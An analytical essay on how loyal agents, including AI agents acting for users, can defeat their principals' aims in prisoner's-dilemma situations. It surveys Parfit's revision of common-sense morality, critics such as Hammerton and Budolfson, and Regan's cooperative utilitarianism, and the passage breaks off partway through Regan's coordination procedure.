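# Team reasoning and Kantian optimization as remedies when loyal agents defeat their own aims

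## Loyal agents and how their loyalty can defeat itself

Lawyers plead for clients, brokers trade for investors, governments negotiate for citizens, and AI agents now make bookings, purchases and deals for their users. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. A loyal agent tries to make its own principal do as well as possible. Principals usually want this, and loyalty works when we consider each agent separately. But when loyal agents of different principals interact, they can produce a result that is worse for every one of those principals than if no agent had been loyal.

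This report covers four of the ways of reasoning that philosophers and economists have proposed to keep agents from defeating their own aims: the philosopher Derek Parfit's revision of common-sense morality, the cooperative utilitarianism of the philosopher and legal scholar Donald Regan, the team reasoning of the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, and the Kantian equilibrium of the economist John Roemer. In each, the agent asks in some form what a group should do together.

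Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives an example of loyal agents defeating their own aims. The police question two partners in crime separately. If both confess, each gets ten years. If both stay silent, each gets two. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets twelve. In the usual version the prisoners choose for themselves, so the problem can seem to be selfishness. In Parfit's version their lawyers choose for them, and neither lawyer is selfish. Confessing saves a lawyer's own client two years whatever the other lawyer does, so two dutiful lawyers get their clients ten years each. If neither had given priority to his own client, the clients would have got two years each.

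### Agent-relative and agent-neutral aims

The lawyers get into difficulty because their aims are agent-relative, meaning that they differ from agent to agent. The aim "that my client does well" gives each lawyer a different target, even though the words are the same. An agent-neutral aim, such as "that the two prisoners together spend as few years in jail as possible", is the same for every agent.

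Parfit combines this distinction with another, between aims about what happens and aims about what the agent itself does. A parent may want her children to be fed, or she may want to feed them herself. The loyal agent's aim is of the first sort, since it wants its principal to do well, no matter who brings that about. Parfit similarly argues that a parent whose child is in danger would be wrong to insist on attempting the rescue if someone else has a better chance of succeeding. So help from another principal's agent serves the loyal agent's aim as well as the same help from the loyal agent itself. The problem arises because each agent could help the other's principal but has no reason of its own to do so.

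### The running dilemma

One AI agent acts for Ada and another for Ben. Each agent has one ticket, which it can keep for its own principal or give to the other agent's principal. A ticket is worth 2 to the agent's own principal if the agent keeps it and 3 to the other principal if the agent gives it away. Each agent chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, and the choices have no other effects.

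Ada gets 2 if her own agent keeps, and Ben's agent adds 3 if it gives. She therefore gets 2 if both agents keep, 3 if both give, 5 if hers keeps while Ben's gives, and nothing if hers gives while Ben's keeps. Ben's benefits work the same way. The table lists Ada's benefit first and Ben's second.

| | Ben's agent keeps | Ben's agent gives |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada's agent keeps** | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |
| **Ada's agent gives** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

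Game theorists call a game with payoffs in this order a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tested one in 1950 on two colleagues, who played it a hundred times in a row, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prison sentences. Ordinary exchange has the same structure, as in the encyclopedia's example of two people who each prefer the other's cap to their own. If each values their own cap at V and the other's at kV, where k > 1, each gets V if both keep their caps and kV if they swap. Setting V at 2 and k at 1.5 gives the numbers in the table.

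If Ben's agent keeps, Ada gets 2 if her agent keeps and 0 if it gives. If Ben's agent gives, Ada gets 5 if her agent keeps and 3 if it gives. In both cases keeping is better for Ada by 2, the value of the ticket her agent would otherwise hand over. Keeping therefore strictly dominates giving, meaning that it does better for an agent's own principal whatever the other agent does. Ada's agent can reach this conclusion without predicting what Ben's agent will do, assuming that it is rational, or knowing what Ben stands to gain.

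A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which no one can do better by changing only their own action. The only one in the table is for both agents to keep. If both give, either agent could raise its principal's benefit from 3 to 5 by keeping. If only one gives, that agent could raise its principal's benefit from 0 to 2 by keeping. If both keep, an agent that switched to giving would lower its principal's benefit from 2 to 0. Both keeping is also the non-cooperative outcome, which results when each agent does the best for its own principal, taking the others' actions as given.

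An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other would be better for someone and worse for no one. This equilibrium, which gives the two principals 2 each, is inefficient because Ada and Ben would both be better off with 3 each. The other three outcomes are all efficient, including the two lopsided ones. For example, any move away from 5 for Ada and 0 for Ben would leave Ada with less. Efficiency alone therefore does not single out mutual giving, since a plan under which Ben's agent always gives and Ada's always keeps would also be efficient.

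The agents could not improve on mutual giving by tossing a coin to decide which of them gives. Each principal would then expect 2.5, the average of 5 and 0, which is more than the 2 from mutual keeping but less than the 3 from mutual giving. If a lone keeper's principal received 7 instead of 5, the coin toss would be worth 3.5 to each principal, and mutual giving would no longer be the best the two agents could arrange.

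The argument so far also doesn't require comparing Ada's benefits with Ben's. If all of Ben's numbers were multiplied by ten, keeping would still dominate, and both principals would still do better if both agents gave than if both kept. A comparison is needed only to add the two principals' benefits together, as a utilitarian would. With the original numbers, the totals are 4 if both agents keep, 5 if one gives and 6 if both give.

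### Direct collective self-defeat

Parfit calls a theory about how to act "directly collectively self-defeating" when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives to each will be worse achieved than if no one had followed it. In the running dilemma, the theory is plain loyalty, the view that each agent ought to do whatever is best for its own principal. Ada and Ben get 2 each if both agents follow it, and 3 each if neither does.

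The word "collectively" matters because no agent's loyalty hurts its own principal. Ada's agent gains her 2 by keeping, whatever else happens. Parfit describes this as a split between "each" and "we". Each agent does the best it can for its principal, but together they do worse for both principals than they could.

The word "directly" excludes a more familiar kind of self-defeat, which is indirect. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, illustrates the indirect kind with a person who tries in every act to make his own life go best and thereby shuts himself out of friendship and love. The trying itself causes the harm in this example, while in other indirect cases people calculate badly or lack information. Direct self-defeat can occur even when agents know all the relevant facts and reason perfectly, so making them more intelligent would not prevent it. As long as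 the aim and the game stayed the same, they would only choose "keep" more reliably.

The problem in the tickets case can also arise when the agents' aims are duties rather than payoffs. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, discusses an example from the philosophers Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau. Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless treated, and each holds one dose of a drug. A dose used on oneself reduces one's own killings by one, while a dose used on the other person reduces theirs by two. Suppose morality gives each of them the aim of not killing. Each then serves that aim best by treating themselves, whatever the other does. But if both do this, each kills two children, whereas each would have killed only one if they had treated each other.

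Agents who share an agent-neutral aim escape the dilemma in the running example. If both agents wanted the total for Ada and Ben to be as high as possible, both would give, because giving would add 3 and keeping only 2, whatever the other did. Parfit argues more generally that theories with common aims cannot be directly self-defeating, because following them never rules out the best outcome. If a set of acts produces the best outcome, no one could have improved it by acting differently, so everyone has successfully followed the theory.

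Even a shared aim, however, can fail to lead people to the best result. Parfit describes two people with a common aim and three possible acts each. If both do the first act, the result is only third-best, but either would make things worse by switching alone. Both are therefore following their theory correctly even though better results are available. Parfit calls the theory indeterminate in such cases and thinks this is a lesser fault. Fullhart calls such theories "possibly" self-defeating and lists Regan among the philosophers who have rejected theories for this reason. Replacing loyalty with a shared aim thus solves the ticket problem but doesn't settle how people who already agree on what they want can achieve it together.

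Philosophers disagree about whether self-defeat counts against a theory. Fullhart argues that it gives no reason to reject one. Parfit thinks it is harmless in a theory of individual self-interest but damaging in a moral theory.

### Fixes that change the game

The running dilemma has obvious practical remedies. One is to fine any agent that keeps. Any fine above 2, charged to the principal, would make giving the dominant choice. With a fine of 3, for example, keeping would bring Ada −1 rather than 0 if Ben's agent keeps, and 2 rather than 3 if Ben's agent gives. Alternatively, the principals could have an enforceable contract that binds both agents to give, but only if both agents sign. The principals get 3 each if both sign and 2 each if either refuses, because both agents then keep, so an agent that signs can only help its own principal.

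Repetition matters because the other agent can respond in later rounds. Suppose the two agents meet repeatedly with no known last meeting, and Ben's agent gives until Ada's agent keeps, then keeps in every later round. If Ada's agent keeps today, Ada gains 2 at once but loses at least 1 in every later round, because she can then get at most 2 a round instead of 3. If more than two further rounds are expected, steady giving is better for her. Parfit does not count any round of such a series as a true dilemma, because it is no longer certain which choice is better for oneself.

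In all these cases a loyal agent gives out of loyalty, and it needs no new way of reasoning because giving is now the best act for its principal. Parfit says such arrangements "abolish the Dilemma", and he does not object to them. They are often good solutions, but they can be inefficient or unachievable, and setting up a system of penalties often requires many people to cooperate, each of whom would gain by leaving the work to the others.

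Roemer (2018), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, objects to repetition on more theoretical grounds. In the standard economic account, players cooperate because others will punish them at the next stage if they do not. Punishing leaves the punisher worse off, so someone must also stand ready to punish those who fail to punish, and so on. If everyone knows that the third stage is the last, nobody in it will bother to punish what happened in the second, so nobody cooperates in the second or, by the same reasoning, in the first. Roemer finds this account too complex, and thinks it forces cooperation into a theory made for something else. He objects equally to the habit in behavioural economics of adding a taste for fairness or a "warm glow" to people's preferences until they prefer to cooperate. In the ticket example, an agent that got a warm glow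 worth more than 2 from giving would give, but its aim would no longer be only that Ada should do well.

That is why the rest of the discussion leaves out repetition, contracts and penalties. The four remedies are for agents who face the table with its numbers, 2, 3, 0 and 5, unchanged. Parfit concedes that pure two-party cases are rare, since one party's choice nearly always affects the other's later conduct. He regards them as a model for cases with many parties, which he thinks are extremely common because one person's choice in a large crowd hardly affects what the others do.

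### What each remedy changes

Parfit changes the aim. Where loyalty on all sides would defeat itself, his revised morality directs the agents to do what will make things go better for each of their principals, which gives them a common aim. Regan starts with people who already share an aim, the best overall consequences, and adds a procedure for finding out who else is ready to cooperate, so that those who are can do the best possible together given how everyone else behaves. Team reasoning changes the unit that decides. An agent that has come to see the choice as one that "we" face works out the best joint plan, which assigns one action to each member of the group, and then does its own part. Kantian optimization keeps the same aim and decider but changes which alternatives the agent compares. In Roemer's (2018) lecture slides, the ordinary "Nash" player asks which strategy is best for him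 given what others are playing, while the Kantian player asks, "What is the single strategy I would most like all of us to play?" If Ada's agent asks the Kantian question, it compares only the two cells in which both agents act alike. Ada gets 2 if neither agent gives and 3 if both do, so her agent gives, without considering Ben's interests.

According to Roemer, the Kantian question comes naturally when people can trust one another to act on the answer, and they build this trust through past dealings or social convention. He does not claim that asking it is rational in a truly one-shot game. Past dealings can give an agent grounds for trust without changing any of the payoffs in the table.

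## Each could do more for the other's principal: Parfit's revision

Parfit develops his remedy using a case about two parents. Each has a child who faces two harms, one somewhat greater than the other. Each parent can save their own child from the lesser harm or the other parent's child from the greater one, and because the parents cannot communicate, neither choice affects the other. Whatever the other parent does, a parent who saves their own child spares that child the lesser harm. But if both parents do this, both children suffer the greater harm, when they would have suffered only the lesser one if each parent had saved the other's child.

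Parfit doesn't specify the sizes of the harms. If we count the lesser harm as 2 and the greater as 3, the case has the same numbers as the running dilemma, but they measure harms avoided instead of tickets.

Parfit uses "common-sense morality" to mean the widely held view that we ought to give some priority to our own children, clients, patients and fellow citizens. This priority has limits, so I ought not to save my child from a bruise if I could instead save a stranger's life. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, Parfit (1979) asked what it would show if we achieved our moral aims less well by doing what we believe we ought to do. His later answer, in *Reasons and Persons*, is that we should revise those beliefs.

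### The three claims of the revision

Parfit separates two parts of a moral theory. Ideal act theory covers what we should all do if we all try and all succeed. Practical act theory covers what each of us ought to do, given that we are often unsure what our acts will bring about and that some people will act wrongly.

Parfit's claim R1 belongs to ideal act theory. Under R1, when common-sense morality is self-defeating, "we should all ideally do what will cause" the aims it gives each of us "to be better achieved". If some people will not comply, the practical claims R2 and R3 apply instead.

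R2 concerns public goods, which benefit people whether or not they help to produce them. Parfit's example is a group of poor fishermen who feed their children from a shrinking stock of fish. Each can feed his own children slightly better by not limiting his catch, but if nobody limits it, all the children eat much worse. Under R2, each parent ought to contribute if he believes there will be at least k contributors, where k is the smallest number at which every contributor's children do better than if nobody had contributed.

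R3 extends the idea to clients, patients, citizens and everyone else to whom we have special obligations. When common-sense morality is self-defeating, each of us ought to give these people "no priority" if he believes "that at least k others will act in the same way".

The words "k others" in R3 should be "k − 1 others", so that the agent counts itself among the k. In the running dilemma k is 2, since neither giver's principal gains unless both agents give. Taken literally, R3 would have Ada's agent wait for two other givers when there is only one other agent. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a review of Parfit's book, restates the claim with k − 1 others, and the rest of this section does the same.

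### The revision in the running dilemma

Under R1, both agents should ideally give, because mutual giving is the only outcome in the table that brings both Ada and Ben more than the 2 they get from mutual keeping. Under R3, Ada's agent should give if it believes that Ben's agent will give. If it believes that Ben's agent will keep, it should keep too, because loyalty applies as before.

R3 depends on what the agent believes, but it doesn't specify how confident the agent must be. One natural way to set a threshold is to compare Ada's expected payoff from giving with the 2 she would get if nobody gave. If Ben's agent gives with probability p, giving brings Ada 3p on average, which exceeds 2 only when p is above two thirds.

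The revision keeps the aim that Ada should do well. Parfit counts it as giving the agents a common aim in the self-defeating cases, that both principals should do better, but "better" still means better by the standard that loyalty already used. Outside those cases, the revision changes nothing. For example, if each ticket were worth only 1.5 to the other principal, mutual giving would bring each principal 1.5, loyalty would not be self-defeating, and both agents should keep their tickets.

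Suppose instead that Ada's ticket is worth 5 to Ben while Ben's is worth only 1 to Ada. If both agents give, Ben gets 5 and Ada gets 1, for a total of 6, compared with 4 if both keep. But Ada does worse than the 2 she would get if both kept, so loyalty has not defeated itself for each of them, and under the revision both agents again keep their tickets. Parfit also describes a simpler and more radical revision, under which everyone always tries to do what best achieves everyone's aims. If we compare benefits across people, Ada's agent would then give, since 5 is more than 2, and Ben's would keep, since 2 is more than 1. Ben would end up with 7 and Ada with nothing.

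Parfit finds the radical version more appealing in theory, but he doesn't think this argument supports it. Given its starting point, Ada's agent has no reason to regard the outcome as an improvement. Anyone who insists that the higher total matters anyway is assuming the agent-neutral view under dispute. He compares Ada's position to that of rich people with bodyguards, who could happily accept a world in which nobody helps strangers in distress.

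He also doesn't think people should always be disposed to act on the revision. Suppose two parents each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. Under R1 both should ideally save the other's, which would rescue six children instead of two. Parents who love their children may find this impossible, and Parfit would rather accept the four extra deaths than have parents lose such love. He finds the exception less plausible for most other obligations. Governments, for instance, ought to be able to stop favouring their own citizens when this would be better for all their citizens. Hired agents seem closer to governments than to parents in this respect.

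### How many givers are enough

Now suppose there are n agents, each with its own principal. Each gift takes 2 from the giver's principal and brings 1 to each of the n − 1 other principals. If m agents give, a giver's principal receives 1 from each of the other m − 1 givers and loses 2, for a net change of m − 3 compared with nobody giving. A keeper's principal gains m.

Givers' principals gain once m is at least 4, so k is 4. With three givers, they break even. The threshold does not depend on group size, provided the group has at least four members. In a smaller group, no principal would be better off even if everyone gave, so loyalty would not be self-defeating. More generally, if a gift costs c and brings b to each other principal, givers' principals gain only when the number of givers exceeds 1 + c/b.

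For ten agents the changes are as follows.

| Agents that give | Change for each giver's principal | Change for each keeper's principal | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 63 |
| 10 | 7 | – | 70 |

An agent that switches from giving to keeping always gains 2 for its own principal, above the threshold as well as below it. Parfit points out that even when k parents contribute and the scheme as a whole benefits their children, each contributor's children would do better still if that contributor dropped out. Love for one's own children is therefore not motive enough to join, and parents still need the moral claim as a reason to contribute.

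With exactly four givers the arrangement is fragile. If one of them drops out, its principal's gain rises from 1 to 3 and the other three principals' gains fall from 1 to 0. Had those three agents foreseen this, the revision would not have required them to give. It does not stop at four givers, though. Any agent that believes at least three others will give ought to give too, so if all ten believe it, all ten give and every principal gains 7. (Parfit assumes for simplicity that extra contributions never go to waste.)

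Below the threshold, the revision differs from utilitarianism. A single gift adds 9 to the other principals' benefits and takes 2 from the giver's own principal, so a utilitarian agent would give even if it were the only one. Under the revision, an agent that expects two others to give should keep.

### Giving to an agent that will give anyway

Suppose Ada's agent is certain that Ben's agent will give. Ada then gets 5 if her agent keeps and 3 if it gives. The revision requires it to give, so Ada's interests can't be the reason for the requirement.

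Parfit's most direct answer is an appeal to fairness. If Ada's agent keeps, Ada free-rides on a sacrifice that leaves Ben 2 worse off. But ordinary morality already condemns this. Adams credits the point to the philosopher Arthur Kuflik, who argued that common-sense morality as it stands forbids a fisherman to fish without restraint while enough others hold back. According to Adams, Parfit granted the point in 1986. R3 then seems more to restate ordinary morality than to revise it, at least for agents who already care about fairness. A strictly loyal agent, whose only aim is that Ada should do well, has no reason to accept either R3 or the appeal to fairness.

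Parfit also argues that it is a mistake to judge an act only by its own effects and ignore what a set of acts does together. When both agents keep, each principal ends up 1 worse off than if both had given. This argument is convincing as an account of why mutual keeping is regrettable. It is less convincing as a reason for Ada's agent to give once Ben's agent is certain to give, because Ada then receives her 3 from Ben's agent whatever her own agent does.

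Parfit's remaining argument starts from promises. If the agents could communicate, loyalty would give them reason to make a joint conditional promise, in which each promises to give if the other promises the same. Ada would get 3 instead of 2, because Ben's agent would give only if Ada's agent had promised. Common-sense morality would then require both agents to keep their word. Parfit takes this to be a sense in which common-sense morality recommends R1. But Ada gains from her agent's promise only because Ben's agent responds to it, and Ben's agent can't respond to a promise that nobody has made. The argument therefore gives loyal agents an excellent reason to want a way of making promises, but a weaker reason to act as though they had made one.

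Parfit's revision rests on a claim about what morality is for. A moral theory, he thinks, answers the question "How should we all act?" and must succeed when we all follow it. He excuses self-defeat in a theory of individual self-interest because such a theory never aimed at collective success. Adams, who rejects the conclusion about morality, compares the self-interest theorist to an investment adviser, who does not promise that her advice will work better if everyone takes it. Many hired agents look rather like the adviser. Parfit's argument has little force against an agent that is loyal only because that is its brief, but it does have force against one that is loyal because it believes that everyone in its position morally ought to put their own principal first.

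Adams adds that a real lawyer aims to keep faith with the client and respect his autonomy as well as to advance his interests, so she may serve her aims worse even if he ends up better off. If Ada had told her agent never to part with the ticket, the agent would break faith with her by taking part in mutual giving, even though it would bring her 3. Parfit could reply that his revision applies only where the agents achieve their aims worse, counting all their aims. A duty to keep faith or respect autonomy would then mean that the revision doesn't apply in some cases, without counting against it in the others.

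### Writing cooperation into the aim

Parfit adds rules to an existing morality, but Hammerton considers agent-relative consequentialism, which has no room for extra rules. On this theory, each agent must always bring about the best outcome, but the ranking of outcomes differs between agents. Plain loyalty has this form if Ada's agent ranks outcomes by how well Ada does. Forcehimes and Semrau object that, on the usual versions of the theory, everyone may have reason to prefer the world in which everyone acts wrongly. Their example is the case of Charlie and Debbie.

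Hammerton answers that this is the same problem as Parfit's, or very nearly, and that it arises for agent-relative theories in general. Parfit's solution then applies here too if we build it into the rankings, so that in a self-defeating case each agent ranks the outcome in which all cooperate above every other outcome. Ada's agent would then rank her possible benefits in the order 3, 5, 2, 0 instead of 5, 3, 2, 0. Its best choice would now be to give if Ben's agent gives, but still to keep if Ben's agent keeps.

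This yields the conduct that R3 requires, but it departs somewhat from loyalty. Hammerton also ranks any outcome in which an agent is one of at least k cooperators above any outcome in which it is not. In the group of ten, an agent would therefore have to prefer being one of four givers, which brings its principal 1, to keeping while the other nine give, which brings its principal 9.

Hammerton answers the charge that such rankings are ad hoc by arguing that small repairs to a plausible theory are legitimate, and that this one corrects the neglect of joint effects that Parfit diagnosed. Parfit would probably welcome the support but resist the relabelling. He objects to common-sense morality because people who follow it do worse by the aims they already have. Ada does better with 5 than with 3, and on Parfit's view her agent can admit this and still think that it ought to give.

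### Must a morality succeed collectively?

Hammerton accepts that self-defeat is a fault that needs a remedy. Budolfson (2024) disagrees in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, arguing that every plausible morality is sometimes self-defeating, so a theory that was never self-defeating would be false.

One of Budolfson's cases puts 1,000 people in isolation booths, where each must choose A or B. If everyone chooses A, each gets 99 units of good. If everyone chooses B, each gets 100. If the choices are mixed, those who chose A get 10 and those who chose B lose 100,000. Everyone knows all this. Budolfson thinks that each person ought to choose A, on any sensible view of morality or self-interest, even though everyone would do better if all chose B. He is right about the risk, because A guarantees at least 10 and B could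 lose 100,000, so B is worth choosing only for someone more than 99.9 per cent sure that all 999 others will choose it.

Parfit would probably reply that the theory is merely indeterminate here, as in his three-act case, because everyone would also have followed it successfully if they had all chosen B.

Budolfson anticipates this and changes the case so that everyone gets 101 if exactly one person chooses A. Now if all choose B, nobody has followed the theory, since anyone could have improved the outcome by switching. Parfit could still reply that everyone has followed the theory when exactly one person chooses A. But nobody in a booth can tell whether they should be the one to choose it. Budolfson's deeper objection is that Parfit judges success only after all the choices are in, whereas a moral theory has to guide people before they choose, on the evidence they have. On that evidence,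 he says, the theory directs everyone to choose A.

Budolfson seems right that a morality would be a bad guide if it ignored what people can expect of one another. But Parfit's revision may not ignore this, since under R3 nobody has to cooperate unless they believe that enough others will. The booth case also isn't much like the ticket case, because a person who knew that the other 999 would choose B would gladly choose B too, while a loyal agent that knew the other would give would still want to keep. Budolfson's argument is a stronger objection to the inference from self-defeat to duty. He discusses pollution, where each of us does better by not cutting emissions but all of us do worse if nobody cuts them. He holds that if we ought to cut them, the reason must be something other than self-defeat, such as the harm that emissions do. If he is right, Parfit's case for giving rests on fairness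 and on the combined effects of the agents' acts.

The booths also show a problem that remains even if Parfit is right about definitions. Suppose both agents in the running dilemma accept R3, and each knows that the other accepts it. Ada's agent should give if it believes that Ben's will, and Ben's agent should give if it believes that Ada's will. If both expect giving, both give and their expectations are correct, but if both expect keeping, both keep and their expectations are also correct. Each agent can therefore know that the other will do what the revision requires without knowing whether that means giving or keeping. Regan's procedure addresses this problem directly.

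## Two people with two buttons: Regan's cooperative utilitarianism

Two agents who accept R3 can both keep their tickets simply because each expects the other to. Two people can go wrong in a similar way even when they have no separate loyalties and want exactly the same thing. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) imagines a world with only two moral agents, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button that he can push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other's choice. The table gives the value of the resulting state of the world.

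| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Each cell needs only one number because there is only one ranking of outcomes, from better to worse overall. Game theorists call this kind of game Hi-Lo. Regan notes that the philosopher Allan Gibbard had already used an almost identical example.

Act-utilitarianism holds that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent in the circumstances. It suits a tradition that treats utilitarianism mainly as a theory of how individuals ought to behave. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, traces that tradition from Henry Sidgwick to Parfit, Peter Singer and effective altruism. Whiff's circumstances include what Poof does. If Poof pushes, Whiff should push too, since the result is then 10 rather than 0. If Poof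 doesn't push, Whiff shouldn't either, since the result is then 6 rather than 0.

Now suppose that neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. Each has done the best he could given what the other did, so both have satisfied act-utilitarianism, but the result is worth 6 when they could have had 10.

Both people would also have satisfied act-utilitarianism by pushing, which fits Parfit's point that following a common aim never rules out the best outcome. Regan concludes that the best outcome requires everyone to follow act-utilitarianism successfully, but that their doing so doesn't guarantee it.

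### Why common sense doesn't rescue the theory

Most people would say that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie defended act-utilitarianism in roughly this way, arguing that rational people of goodwill who know the facts, and know this about each other, will choose the acts that lead to the highest value. Regan agrees that both should obviously push, but he objects that Mackie's argument never uses the act-utilitarian principle. If neither man pushes, each has still satisfied that principle.

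An agreement to push doesn't solve the problem either. If both break it, the value is 6, and each was right not to push given that the other didn't.

Another defence appeals to probabilities. If Whiff thinks Poof is equally likely to push or not, pushing is worth 5 on average and not pushing is worth 3, so he should push, and Poof can reason the same way. But this defence depends on the numbers. Regan considers a variant in which the value is 5 if Whiff alone pushes. At even odds, Whiff does better on average by pushing (7.5 against 3), while Poof does better by not pushing (5.5 against 5). They end up with 5, even worse than the 6 they would get if neither pushed.

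They also can't rely on symmetry, the idea that two people in the same position must have the same duty. Suppose the value is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. If they have to act alike, they should both push, but that gets them only 3, when they could get 4 by acting differently.

### Adaptability

Regan says that agents satisfy a theory when they do what it requires, not merely when they accept it or try to follow it. He thinks two intuitions lie behind the long dispute among utilitarians. One is that anyone who satisfies the right theory should produce the best consequences he can in his own circumstances. The other is that if everyone satisfies it, they should together produce the best consequences that any joint plan could. We can call these individual success and collective success.

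Act-utilitarianism guarantees individual success but not collective success. Another theory might require each man to do his part in the plan that would be best if everyone followed it. That theory would guarantee collective success but not individual success, because Whiff would have to push even if Poof didn't, which would bring 0 instead of 6.

Regan's standard, adaptability, covers these two cases and everything between them. A theory is adaptable if, in any situation, the agents who satisfy it together produce the best consequences that any joint plan of theirs could, given the behaviour of the agents who don't satisfy it. This has to hold whoever and however many the satisfiers are. If the satisfiers can influence the other agents, those agents' "behaviour" includes how they would respond.

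An adaptable theory guarantees collective success, because when everyone satisfies it, the group of satisfiers includes everyone. It also guarantees individual success. If one satisfier could have improved the result by changing only his own act, the satisfiers as a group could have done better, and the theory wouldn't be adaptable.

The converse doesn't hold. Suppose a third person doesn't satisfy the theory and their acts don't affect the outcome. Collective success now guarantees nothing, since not everyone satisfies the theory. Individual success allows Whiff and Poof to end up with 6, but adaptability requires the two of them to get 10.

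### The impossibility proof

Regan calls a theory "exclusively act-oriented" if the act an agent does from a list of options, such as pushing and not pushing, fully determines whether he satisfies the theory. How he decides, what he believes and what he is trying to do are irrelevant. Regan argues that the usual versions of act-utilitarianism and rule-utilitarianism are exclusively act-oriented, and so is utilitarian generalization, the view that each person should do what would be best if everyone in a similar position did it.

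In the button case, such a theory must pick out at least one of the two acts for Whiff, given what Poof does, and Whiff satisfies the theory if and only if he does an act it picks out. The same goes for Poof. Regan then shows that no theory of this kind can be adaptable:

1. Suppose that some exclusively act-oriented theory is adaptable, and that Poof doesn't push.
2. Whiff can't satisfy the theory by pushing. That would bring 0 when he could have had 6, and an adaptable theory guarantees individual success.
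3. The theory has to pick out at least one act, so it picks out not pushing. Whiff therefore satisfies it just by not pushing.
4. By the same reasoning, if Whiff doesn't push, Poof satisfies the theory just by not pushing.
5. So if neither pushes, both satisfy the theory. But they have produced 6 and could have produced 10, so the theory isn't adaptable after all.

The proof uses only individual and collective success, so it shows that no exclusively act-oriented theory can guarantee even those two. Regan thinks the same argument works for voting, paying taxes, conserving resources and any other case where people can be stuck in an inferior pattern that nobody can improve alone.

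The third step depends on the theory being exclusively act-oriented. Without that restriction, a theory could require Whiff not to push and also to do something else. In Regan's deliberately silly example, each man must push if the other pushes, and otherwise must not push and must think of a higher number than any the other is thinking of. They can't both satisfy this rule when neither pushes, so they can both satisfy it only by pushing. The rule is adaptable in this case, but only because at least one man fails it on irrelevant grounds when neither pushes.

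Any requirement a theory adds beyond the act itself must therefore help people coordinate. Requiring an infallible method for finding the right act according to act-utilitarianism wouldn't be enough. If neither man pushed his button, both could have applied the method perfectly, since not pushing was the right act for each given what the other did. A requirement to try to follow the best set of rules isn't exclusively act-oriented, but it isn't adaptable either, because someone can try hard and still do something terrible.

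### Cooperating with whoever else is cooperating

Under Regan's own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, each agent ought to cooperate, "with whoever else is co-operating", to produce the best consequences possible given how everyone else behaves. He sets this out in five steps:

1. Be ready to do your part in the best joint plan for the cooperators, whoever they turn out to be.
2. Find out which other agents are also ready and understand the situation, including who else is cooperating.
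3. Find out how the remaining agents are behaving, or how they would respond.
4. Work out the best joint plan for the cooperators, including yourself, given that behaviour.
5. Do your part in it.

If both Whiff and Poof satisfy the theory, each identifies the other as a cooperator, both see that the best plan is to push, and they get 10. According to the essay *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, if Poof has decided for other reasons not to push, Whiff should establish that Poof isn't available to cooperate and then not push either, which secures 6. So the theory can require Whiff not to push, but if neither man pushes, at least one of them has failed to satisfy it, either because he was unwilling to cooperate or because he made a mistake.

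Cooperation in Regan's sense requires more than doing the right acts. Suppose that not pushing is in each man's own interest, but Poof is selfish and misinformed and pushes because he thinks it will benefit him. Whiff predicts this and pushes too. They get 10, but Poof wasn't cooperating. Real cooperators share a goal, understand the situation and know these things about each other. In principle they could also have beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on without end, but Regan requires only the first few levels, provided that nobody has a false belief at a higher level.

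### The regress

This looks circular, because Whiff should push if Poof is cooperating, but whether Poof is cooperating seems to depend on whether he thinks Whiff is cooperating, and so on. Regan found an early version of his idea in the work of the economist Roy Harrod. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison had dismissed that version as either circular or self-contradictory.

Part of Regan's answer is that Whiff can hold himself ready to cooperate whatever Poof does. If nobody else is available, the best plan for his group of one is the best act in the circumstances. Regan compares him to a lone volunteer at a lifeboat that needs a crew of two, who can only offer to help and wait. Whiff needs to know that Poof has reasoned correctly and will act on his own conclusion, but he doesn't need to base his decision on whether Poof will push.

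The harder problem is how the cooperators identify one another, since any of them could make a mistake. Suppose each man just checks that the other is willing, works out the best plan and acts on it. Poof is willing but wrongly concludes that the best plan is for Whiff alone to push. Whiff follows the procedure correctly and pushes, but Poof doesn't, so the value is 0.

Even if Whiff checked Poof's reasoning before acting, Poof might make his first mistake while checking Whiff's reasoning, so they would need to check the checks, and so on forever. If they instead had a single step in which each also checked for mistakes made in that step, Whiff couldn't know what he ought to conclude until he knew what Poof ought to conclude, which would depend on what Whiff ought to conclude.

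Regan avoids both problems with a loop. Slightly simplified, each agent does the following:

1. Start by counting every other agent as a possible cooperator. Remove any who will break off the procedure improperly or fail to act on their own conclusions.
2. Work out how the agents outside the group behave, and find the best joint plan for yourself and those still in it.
3. Check whether anyone still in the group has made a mistake so far. If so, remove them and return to step 2.
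4. If nobody has, check whether anyone still in the group is going round again. If so, remove those who aren't and go round again too. If nobody is, stop and do your part in the plan.

Suppose Poof makes his first mistake at step 3, where he wrongly decides that Whiff has made an error. He removes Whiff and repeats the steps. At step 4 Whiff sees that Poof is repeating them, so he does the same, and this time he finds Poof's mistake. He removes Poof, sees that Poof won't push, and doesn't push either, so they get 6 instead of 0.

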